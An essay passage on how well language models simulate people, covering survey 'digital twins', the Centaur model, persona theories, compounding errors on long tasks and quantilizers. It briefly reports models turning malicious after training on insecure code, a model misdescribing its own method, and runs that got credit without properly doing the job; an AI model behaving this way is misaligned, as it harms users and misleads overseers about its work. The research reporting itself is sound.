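The other two distortions push the answers in a particular direction. The twins trusted other people more than the real participants did, and were more willing to pay taxes for health care and more accepting of hiring algorithms. Peng and colleagues call these ideological biases and suggest they may come from the training text or post-training. Finally, the twins knew too much and reasoned too well. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they didn't show some common human biases, such as a preference for the middle option in a set of three. A study of how well shoppers understand hidden fees would be worthless if every respondent knew the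 rules.

Better data about each person reduces several of these problems. In Park's study, simulated answers varied 70 per cent as much as real ones when they were based on demographic facts, and 87 per cent as much when they were based on interviews and survey answers combined. The richer twins' answers also matched the real person's more often than they matched a generic simulation's. But the simulated attitudes were still too strongly correlated. The average correlation between pairs of survey answers was 0.12 among real people, 0.21 among the richer twins and 0.36 among demographic simulations. Real populations include more people with unexpected combinations of views, such as a regular churchgoer who is liberal on most social questions.

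Training a model on other participants' answers to the same questions reduced most of these distortions further and raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent, but this requires asking real people the questions first. Neither method made the twins less rational in the economic games.

### Changes of mind

Many uses of a twin depend on predicting how someone would react to something new, such as a price rise or a campaign message. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, tested this separately from predicting people's current views. They interviewed 54 people about health care, surveillance cameras and housing rules, and also asked how their opinions would change under new conditions. For example, they asked how people would feel about the cameras if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem.

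The best system was right about current beliefs 77.6 per cent of the time, against 84.8 per cent for people who answered again two weeks later. On opinions under new conditions, the best model scored 68.6 per cent and people's own consistency was 85.7 per cent, so the gap grew from about 7 points to 17. The human figures are rough because only 13 people returned for a second session. The scoring for new conditions was generous, counting a prediction as right if it came within two steps on a ten-point scale or one step on a five-point scale.

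Most errors came from failing to predict that someone would change her mind at all. On health care, GPT-4o was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether an opinion would change. When it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time. A campaign that tested its messages on such twins would wrongly conclude that many of the messages had no effect.

The models also generalized poorly from one subject to another. When GPT-4o had to predict a person's current views on one subject from an interview about a different one, its accuracy fell from 75 per cent to 59 per cent, roughly what it scored with only demographic facts. An interview about cameras, for example, apparently gave it almost no information about the person's views on housing. This kind of distribution shift matters most for a twin, since people usually build one to ask about something the person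 hasn't discussed.

### Uses within tolerance

Current models imitate people well enough to test a draft questionnaire or suggest ideas, because real respondents will expose any mistake before it affects a decision. They are also good enough to choose which few of 50 possible messages to test on people, if the messages resemble those in experiments that models have already predicted well. The model only has to identify promising messages, so it hardly matters how accurately it estimates the size of each effect.

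The size of an effect matters for deciding how many people to recruit, so a researcher would first have to scale down the model's forecast of it, using results from similar experiments on people.

A model's rough national figure on a familiar political question may also be accurate enough for, say, a journalist who wants to know whether a president is popular. But the journalist can usually find that in recent polls for free. For an unfamiliar subject, a small group or an event in the news, the typical errors of 7 to 15 points are too large for most decisions that people would pay for a survey to inform. A correction based on a small human sample can remove much of the bias in an average, but the estimate then depends mostly on the human answers.

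Models are most tempting to use for questions that nobody can put to real people, such as how a country would react to a policy it has never tried. Nobody can measure a model's error on such questions beforehand, and HugAgent's results on new conditions are a reason to expect the error to be large. A simulation couldn't give reliable odds, but it could still suggest possible reactions for a government to prepare for.

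When a model predicts individuals' answers, how much error is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. If answers are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 between people's answers and their twins' means that someone whose twin is keener than the median has a 56 per cent chance of being keener than the median herself. A shop that posts catalogues might profit from that small advantage over a coin toss, but a hospital that needs to know whether an unconscious patient would refuse a blood transfusion should ask her family.

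## Does the model think as people do, or only produce what they produce?

A model can give the same answer as a person without reaching it in the same way. Models seem to use many of the same concepts as the people whose writing they learned from, but where researchers have been able to examine the steps between question and answer, those steps often differ from a person's. The difference matters most in untested situations, because a model's past good answers are reassuring only if the process that produced them still works there.

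### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass Turing's test without thinking. Its makers write and store every sensible conversation that could take place in the time allowed. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When she types again, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them. All the intelligence in the replies came from the people who wrote them.

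Block used the machine to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual or possible situation, yet only one of them might be intelligent. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, without appeal to its inner processes.

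Nobody could build Block's machine, because if an interrogator had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there would be 10^90 possible sequences after 30 turns, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. His argument doesn't depend on the machine being practical, since it concerns what intelligence is. But a real network with a few hundred billion weights can't store a reply to every conversation, so it has to work out most of its replies. Good conversation is therefore evidence that a model computes something, although the computation may be nothing like a person's.

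### Predicting every writer

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a language model probably computes very differently from the people it imitates, because predicting text is a different task from writing it. A mathematician can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model that predicts what follows the equals sign has to find the factors, which is much harder when the primes are long. The model also has to predict every kind of writer, not just one. Yudkowsky concluded that the model's task is harder than being a person, and that it would be surprising if a system that learned to do it thought as people do.

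Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He agreed that nothing about the task stops a text predictor at the human level, but he rejected the comparison of difficulty. Human brains also predict what the eyes and ears will register next, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. People do it only well enough to live their lives, so a fair comparison has to specify how well each task must be done. Neither task is simply harder, since a person couldn't match GPT-4 at predicting text and GPT-4 would fail at most of what a person does all day. Kulveit thought the real differences lay in the data each system predicts, how it is built and what limits it has.

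Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly wanted to rebut the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. I think Kulveit's objection succeeds against the broader conclusion, because the difficulty of a task doesn't determine what method a system will find for it. We therefore have to investigate whether a model's method resembles a person's.

### The actress and the drunks

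Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more specific argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who studies the drunks in a bar until she can predict what each of them will say. She doesn't need to get drunk to do this, and drinking would make her worse at it, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober.

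People often predict each other by putting themselves in the other person's place. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, a friend can let himself feel a little angry and see what he would do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this works because human brains are built alike. A network starts training with no such resemblance, so there is no reason to expect it to learn the same shortcut. They add that reasoning well about an uncertain event usually means keeping track of several possible outcomes at once rather than playing out a single one in detail.

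The argument is convincing for drunkenness, which interferes with prediction, but weaker for skills. An actress who had to predict an accountant's figures would really have to do the sums, even if she was only playing an accountant. The same goes for a model that continues a worked solution in mathematics. So a good predictor has to do some of what people do in their heads, in some form, but it only needs to represent other things, such as tiredness and drunkenness. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that what lies behind a model's human-like mask isn't very human-like at all, but their example shows only that it doesn't have to be human-like.

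### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic also distinguish the network from the character it plays. Under their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They claim that someone who understands the Assistant's personality, beliefs and aims can predict most of what the system will do, but they don't claim that the network itself resembles a person.

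Some of their evidence comes from how training in one area affects behaviour in another. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write computer code with security holes in response to ordinary requests. The model then began to talk about harming people and taking over the world, though its training had mentioned neither. This makes sense if training changes the network's picture of who is answering, because a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The theory also predicts that the effect can be prevented by having the training requests ask for insecure code, since writing it is then just following instructions. When the requests did ask for it, the model didn't become malicious in general.

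A network can also learn how a character behaves from a description. Another group trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

The other main evidence comes from the network's internal activity. Researchers can break this activity down into features, each of which tends to be active when a particular concept is present. Features found in a base model mostly still work after post-training. One feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls the malicious behaviour is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Other researchers found a direction in the internal activity of assistants that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists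 in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

These findings are good evidence that assistants reuse concepts learned from human writing. Marks and colleagues warn that the true amount of reuse may be smaller than the findings suggest, because the features researchers can interpret may come disproportionately from human text. Even two people who share the concepts of "cost" and "risk" can reason about them in completely different ways.

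Models also make mistakes that hardly any person would. Some that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was correct, answered that it wasn't, and then apologised and reversed its answer. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to one in a novel, where a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may not know the real boiling point, but she is still writing a character. Likewise, they think the network is portraying a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it accurately.

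This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the persona, and unhuman behaviour counts only as evidence of the network's limits, almost nothing counts against the theory. The theory is stronger when it makes predictions in advance, as with the explicit requests for insecure code. The explanation also doesn't help someone whose invoice is wrong. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a persona with human-like intentions can still fail in ways that no human assistant would.

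### Behind the persona

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. At the other, the network has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. In between, the network might have acquired a simple mechanism for choosing personas. For instance, a network trained to keep users talking might learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention, even if no persona had that aim.

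One experiment shows that a post-trained model isn't a pure predictor of text. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would be given a probability problem, which it likes, and tails meant it would be asked to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the message, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

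The Assistant wasn't speaking in this text, and its preferences shouldn't affect a coin. The network may have acquired the preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into everything it writes. Marks and colleagues don't think that current evidence settles which. They also expect that much more post-training could make the persona a less complete guide. (What all this means for safety depends on further questions about trust and testing.)

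### Centaur

Psychologists have long tested theories of how people think by writing them as programs and comparing the programs' choices with people's. Centaur, the Llama model that Marcel Binz's team trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, is the best-known attempt to do this with a language model. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team left the 70 billion original weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of that number. Only the participants' choices counted towards the training loss, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions.

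The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. It predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. They also tested it on experiments outside the training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar learning game with magic carpets, and another offered three options where similar games in the training data had offered two. Converting each model's average loss into a probability gives the typical probability it assigned to the choice a person made.

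| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story (magic carpets) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure (three options) | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur also predicted answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had excluded logical reasoning from its training. It therefore learned something more general than the habits of particular participants. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a model of human cognition and a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

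Centaur's critics mostly accept the figures but dispute what they mean. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Mark Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It proposes no mechanisms of thought, and they expect the same method would work on almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not people produced them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. In tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. This is because the model can reread the digits in its input, while a person has to hold them in mind.

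### Prediction and simulation

A model can predict a person's choices very well for a shallow reason. Suppose a woman plays two slot machines 100 times. She plays the left one 55 times, realises that it has stopped paying, and plays the right one the other 45 times. A model that always guesses she will repeat her last choice correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 plays. But if the model plays by itself, it never switches machines, because it always repeats its last choice.

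Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur has this problem. In one game, the first option paid out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, and after 50 turns the odds swapped. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Llama behaved more like the learner. The learner was a standard psychological model, so this game didn't compare Centaur with people directly.

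Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with human data on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur hadn't seen this test in training. It made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

The two teams disagree on one task. People choosing between two options explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play such a game by itself, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left didn't affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. Binz's team measured total rewards and estimated exploration, while Namazova's tracked how often the model picked the better option on each turn. Different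 sequences of choices can earn similar totals, but the findings on exploration still conflict. Until someone resolves this, it would be unwise to use Centaur in place of participants in a study of exploration.

Other critics removed information from Centaur's input to find out what it relied on. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding used the four tasks on which it fitted people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they deleted everything except the sequence of choices. When they replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, Centaur mostly kept predicting the participants' actual choices.

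Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and relies on statistical cues. The test with the false instruction is the weakest part of their case. The input still contained the participant's real choices, which showed her ignoring the instruction, so a good predictor should have expected her to keep ignoring it. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence, because a model that doesn't need to know what the task is can't be getting its whole advantage from an account of how people do it. Xie and Zhu report a similar result in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur beat the specialised models when it saw only past choices, but on other tasks it did worse than them when it saw the task without past choices.

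But Centaur predicted significantly better with the full, correct instructions than with any of Liu and Ding's altered versions, so it makes some use of the task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that four tasks can't refute the whole approach but are enough to "shift the burden of proof", which seems fair. Much of what Centaur has learned is that people tend to repeat themselves or alternate in regular ways. This is true and useful for prediction but explains little about how they think.

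Binz and colleagues also found that, after the extra training, Centaur's internal activity better predicted brain scans of people playing one of the games, although the model had never seen a brain scan. This could mean that the model and the brain share a process, or only that both keep track of the same facts about the game, such as which option has just paid out.

### Answers, goals and ideas

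General-purpose models can be tested similarly. If a model reasoned as people do, its answers should be harsh or unsure in the same cases as theirs. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to a bad outcome. For text, the best model's average answers accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers. By comparison, the average answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half's, after a correction for the smaller samples.

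Wu and colleagues considered whether the models might differ from people because they are cleverer. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people were right 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini matched people's answers better in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. The researchers also checked the quality of the human data by repeating 15 experiments with new participants. The new participants' averages accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the original averages, and Gemini's for 62 per cent.

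The fit between models and people could range from nearly perfect to nearly none, even across experiments in the same paper. Larger models matched people better, but this fit improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests. The newest models in the comparison were from April 2026.

Differences in process are easier to see when people decide for themselves what to do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models, including Centaur, in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six recipes, but nobody was paid for learning them.

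People typically worked on several potions and then practised the recipes they had found in rotation. They guessed correctly on 40 per cent of turns and scored 64 per cent in the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but worse in the test, because they tended to find one recipe and repeat it. Centaur changed potions more often than people did and learned fewer recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in its choice of potions and did very well in the test, but its runs were too similar to one another.

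Many people also tried combinations of ingredients in the order in which they appeared on the screen, first with second, first with third, and so on, so they only had to remember their place. None of the models searched like this. They had a complete record of past guesses in their input and didn't need to, but shortening the record didn't make them start. Telling two of the models to act as the human participants also made little difference. The models were from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Molinaro and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 play on the same screen as people, and their conclusions stayed the same.

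In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set models the much harder task of reproducing how a particular person develops ideas. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers. A model read an author's earlier papers and then had to explain how that author would approach a problem in a new area. Three senior doctoral students judged 100 results for each method and model. When GPT-5.1 had only the earlier papers, the students thought it had transferred the author's way of thinking in 2 per cent of cases and had simply imitated past research in 51 per cent, for example by proposing the same technique again. Adding recent papers from the new area raised the success rate only to 4 per cent.

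These percentages are rough, because the judges agreed with each other only moderately and a published introduction is a tidied version of someone's thinking. A human colleague who had read the same papers might not score very highly either. A comparison within the study is more informative. When Gu and colleagues trained two small models on many authors' papers, the models' wording moved closer to the authors' own, but another language model gave them lower scores for following the authors' premises and logic.

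### How a model adds

Addition is one of the few cases in which researchers have compared a model's internal steps with its own account of them. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another, working in parallel, computed the last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the only number of about the right size that ends in 5.

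When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. This didn't match the method it had used, because it had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in training required the two to agree. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations people have written. But most sums in text appear without any working, so it had to find its own way of getting them right.

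A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is weaker evidence than a person's. People misdescribe their own thinking too, but a pupil who says she carried the 1 usually did. The model's explanation shows how a person would have justified the answer, so finding out how the model produced it requires another method.

### Cases nobody has tested

There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. A shopkeeper who needs no other sums could test them all, and if the model got every one right, its method wouldn't matter to her. If she also needed to add pairs of 20-digit numbers, there would be about 8 × 10^39 possible sums, so she could test only a tiny sample and would have to rely on the method for the rest. Carrying works for numbers of any length. A method that found only the approximate size and the last digit could get every two-digit sum right, but it would leave most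 of the digits in between undetermined in a 20-digit sum, and she couldn't have detected this from the two-digit results.

Most jobs are more like the 20-digit sums. Suppose a hospital uses a drug at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, rounded to the nearest 10 milligrams, and tests two models on patients who weigh between 66 and 74 kilograms. One model calculates the dose from the patient's weight, while the other has learned that the dose is nearly always 70 milligrams. Both get every test right. But for a patient who weighs 40 kilograms, the second model prescribes 70 milligrams when the correct dose is 40.

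The hospital can tell the models apart without looking inside them, by changing only the weight in one patient's notes and seeing whether the dose changes. Liu and Ding used the same idea when they changed Centaur's instructions. Tracing a model's features could also reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. But if Marks and colleagues are right about which features are easiest to interpret, the least human shortcuts may be the hardest to find.

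An opaque model can still be reliable. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without modelling how they fold. They think a simulated participant could be just as useful to psychologists without explaining anything, if it behaved like a person when running by itself and in experiments it hadn't seen.

A reliable process doesn't have to be a human one. A hospital that needs a model to multiply correctly can use one that works like a pocket calculator. The process has to resemble a person's only when we want to predict what people will do in new situations, including the mistakes they will make. A phone company that wants to know how many digits its customers can remember needs a model that starts to forget after about seven, and a model that recalls 256 would be useless for this.

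## Does a small gap stay small over long tasks and under optimisation?

A model's own mistakes can take it into situations that nobody tested. On a long task, an early mistake can affect every later step, so an error rate that hardly matters over ten steps can ruin a task of a thousand. Choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs also magnifies small scoring errors, because it favours the rare outputs whose scores are too high. Neither effect is inevitable, and by 2026 models could finish some tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

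### Leaving the demonstrator's path

Suppose a program learns to drive by copying a careful driver. In the situations she encounters, it chooses a different action from hers with probability e at each step. Eventually it puts two wheels on the verge. The driver never did that, so the program has no examples of how to get back on the road, and in the worst case it makes a mistake at every step from then on.

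Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast the cost can grow. The chance that the program has slipped by step t is at most e × t. If every step from the slip onwards costs 1, then e × t is also the most that step t can cost on average. Over T steps, this adds up to

expected cost ≤ e(1 + 2 + … + T) = eT(T + 1)/2

The total penalty is therefore of order eT². With an error rate e of one in 1,000, the average penalty is up to 5 for a drive of T = 100 steps and up to 20 for 200 steps. If each slip added a penalty of 1 and had no further effects, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

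This is a worst case, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to tasks in which the cost does grow with the square of the length. The paper also shows when the cost grows more slowly. If the expert could take over after any slip and keep the extra cost below u, the total is at most u × e × T. But e is now the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, and copying the expert's own trips does little to keep that rate low. The paper's method, DAgger, lets the program drive, asks the expert what she would have done at each point, adds her answers to the data and trains the program again. After enough rounds, the data include examples of what to do when the car is on the verge.

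A base model is in the position of the program before DAgger, because it learns from people's text but has to continue its own.

### Errors and repairs

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made a similar argument about language models. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of reasonable ones, and no later token can bring it back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.1 per cent, that chance falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that the chance of success halves about every 700 tokens at that error rate, and about every 70 if e is 1 per cent. LeCun was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

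The algebra is right, but it assumes that errors are equally likely at every token, independent of each other and impossible to correct. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Branwen disputed the assumption that errors can't be corrected in a 2023 reply, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites. A model can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so its chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

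To see how much this matters, suppose that a model that has gone wrong has a probability r of repairing the error at each later step. The chance that it is on track after n steps is then

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^n

The second term fades as n grows, and the first doesn't depend on n at all. With e at 0.001, as before, the results are:

| Repair rate per step | On track after 1,000 steps | On track after 10,000 steps |
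|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 98% |

A model that takes 20 steps on average to repair an error is on track 98 per cent of the time, however long the task is.

Some errors can't be repaired, though, such as a mistaken email that has already been sent. If one error in 20 is permanent, the chance of a permanent error is 0.00005 per step. Even with a repair rate of 0.05 for the others, the model's chance of being on track falls to 93 per cent after 1,000 steps and about 60 per cent after 10,000. LeCun's formula still describes the permanent errors, but the half-life is about 14,000 steps instead of 700.

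*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could correct errors planted in their reasoning. Every model corrected some of them, but all except DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 ended up clearly less accurate than without the planted errors. One participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* expected models to have most trouble where people don't think in public. Forum threads are full of mistakes followed by corrections, while a scientific paper shows only the finished argument. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for the missing examples of correction, because the model practises on its own text, including its mistakes, and is rewarded only if the final answer is right.

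Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the record of earlier answers, the models were wrong more often at turn 100. One would expect this from a text predictor, since a document full of wrong sums usually continues with more of them. Larger models had the same problem, but recent models that reason before they answer did not.

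*Beyond Exponential Decay* questions the remaining assumption, that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong, and argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. This concentration alone has little effect on the chance that a whole text is right. If 50 key tokens in a text of 1,000 each have a 1 per cent error rate and the rest are perfect, the whole text is right about 61 per cent of the time, the same as if every token had a 0.05 per cent error rate. The chance of a fully correct text falls more slowly with length only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text.

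An engineer can also split the 1,000 steps into 20 parts of 50, check each part and have the model redo any that fail. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.999, it gets each part right 95 per cent of the time, so the whole task takes only about 1,050 steps on average. Even if the check misses one faulty part in 20, the whole task comes out right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without checks.

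### When the growth disappears

Imitation can sometimes avoid the quadratic growth without any repairs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies a program that learns from complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, as language models do. It assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the program could represent her behaviour exactly and uses the same weights at every step. Under these conditions, the guaranteed limit on the program's chance of acting differently from her at any point in the task depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. If that chance is 1 per cent and the task is worth £100, the expected loss is at most about £1, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

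This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's result, which takes the error rate per step as given. That rate can fall as the task gets longer, because a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same behaviour. If a task's value grows with its length, the loss grows only in proportion. Quadratic growth can return when the demonstrator's choices are partly random, as a writer's are, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In Foster and colleagues' tests with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Their simplified tests on language gave a similar but less clear result.

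For language models, the most doubtful condition is that the model can represent the demonstrator exactly, since human writers may fall outside the model class. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that next-token training can then produce a much worse model than the best one in that class. They measure each model's error by squared Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities of whole texts. The trained model's distance can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the best model has a distance of 0.0001 on texts of 1,000 tokens, next-token training might produce one with a distance of around 0.1.

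Changing the loss doesn't remove this factor if training still adds up a separate score for each token. A method that compares whole texts can avoid it in principle. But for a simplified class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with the length of the text. These are worst-case results, so we can't infer from them how large the factor is for any actual language model.

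### How long models work before failing

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software and research tasks that models can finish. It times skilled people on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, this time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, and a doubling in leading models' horizon about every 129 days since 2023.

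These figures rule out the most pessimistic version of LeCun's argument. A model whose chance of success halved every 700 tokens would rarely write more than a few pages without failing, and a 12-hour software job takes far more text than that.

Small gains in accuracy per step help to explain the rapid growth. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs an error, Sinha and colleagues calculate the number of steps it can complete with success rate s as

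H = ln s / ln p

Raising the accuracy per step, p, from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises H, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of one half, from 69 to 693. A gap that looks negligible on a short test can therefore determine whether a model finishes a long task. On the running-total task, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

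It is hard to keep the tests difficult enough for new models. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or longer, and METR acknowledges that relatively few are too hard for the latest models. As of October 2026, newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. If the trend continued, the best models would have a horizon of around 60 hours in December 2026.

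A 50 per cent horizon is also the wrong figure for most jobs. In February 2026, the published horizon of Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about one hour at 80 per cent. METR later corrected the 14.5 hours to 12. If models failed at a constant rate per hour, cutting a task to a third of its length would raise the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent. In practice the task has to be much shorter than that, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and models fail at some of the short ones too.

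Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes to be illegitimate, meaning that the model got the score without properly doing the job. This is a different problem from an error that compounds, and it can occur in a single step.

### Searching for the highest score

Suppose a charity uses a model in place of its donors to predict how much each draft of a letter would raise. The letters' true values and the model's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of £1 per reader, and the errors average zero. If the charity picks a letter at random, the prediction is right on average. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10 letters, the prediction is typically £1.09 too high, and with 10,000 letters it is £2.72 too high. The winning letter tends to be better than average, but its score also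 tends to be too high, because letters that the model overrates are more likely to score highest.

The charity still gains in this example, since the winning letter actually raises £2.72 more than average. The danger comes from rare letters on which the model is badly wrong. One draft in 100,000, say, might imply that the reader owes tax. The model was trained on few letters like it and predicts large donations, but sending it would cause a scandal. A test on a few hundred random drafts would almost certainly miss such a letter, but a search through a million would almost certainly find one.

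Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the letters that human fundraisers would write. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No letter becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected cost of harmful letters can't grow by more than that factor either:

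expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost for the trusted distribution

If fundraisers write the tax letter once in 100,000 letters and the scandal costs £1 million, the expected cost is £10 per letter. A quantilizer raises this to at most £100 with q at 0.1, and to at most £1,000 with q at 0.01. A search that always takes the highest-scoring letter could cost the full £1 million. The bound holds even if the charity doesn't know which letters are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep costs this low. Drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the best is a common shortcut with a similar guarantee. It makes any output at most n times as likely, because the output has to be among the n draws.

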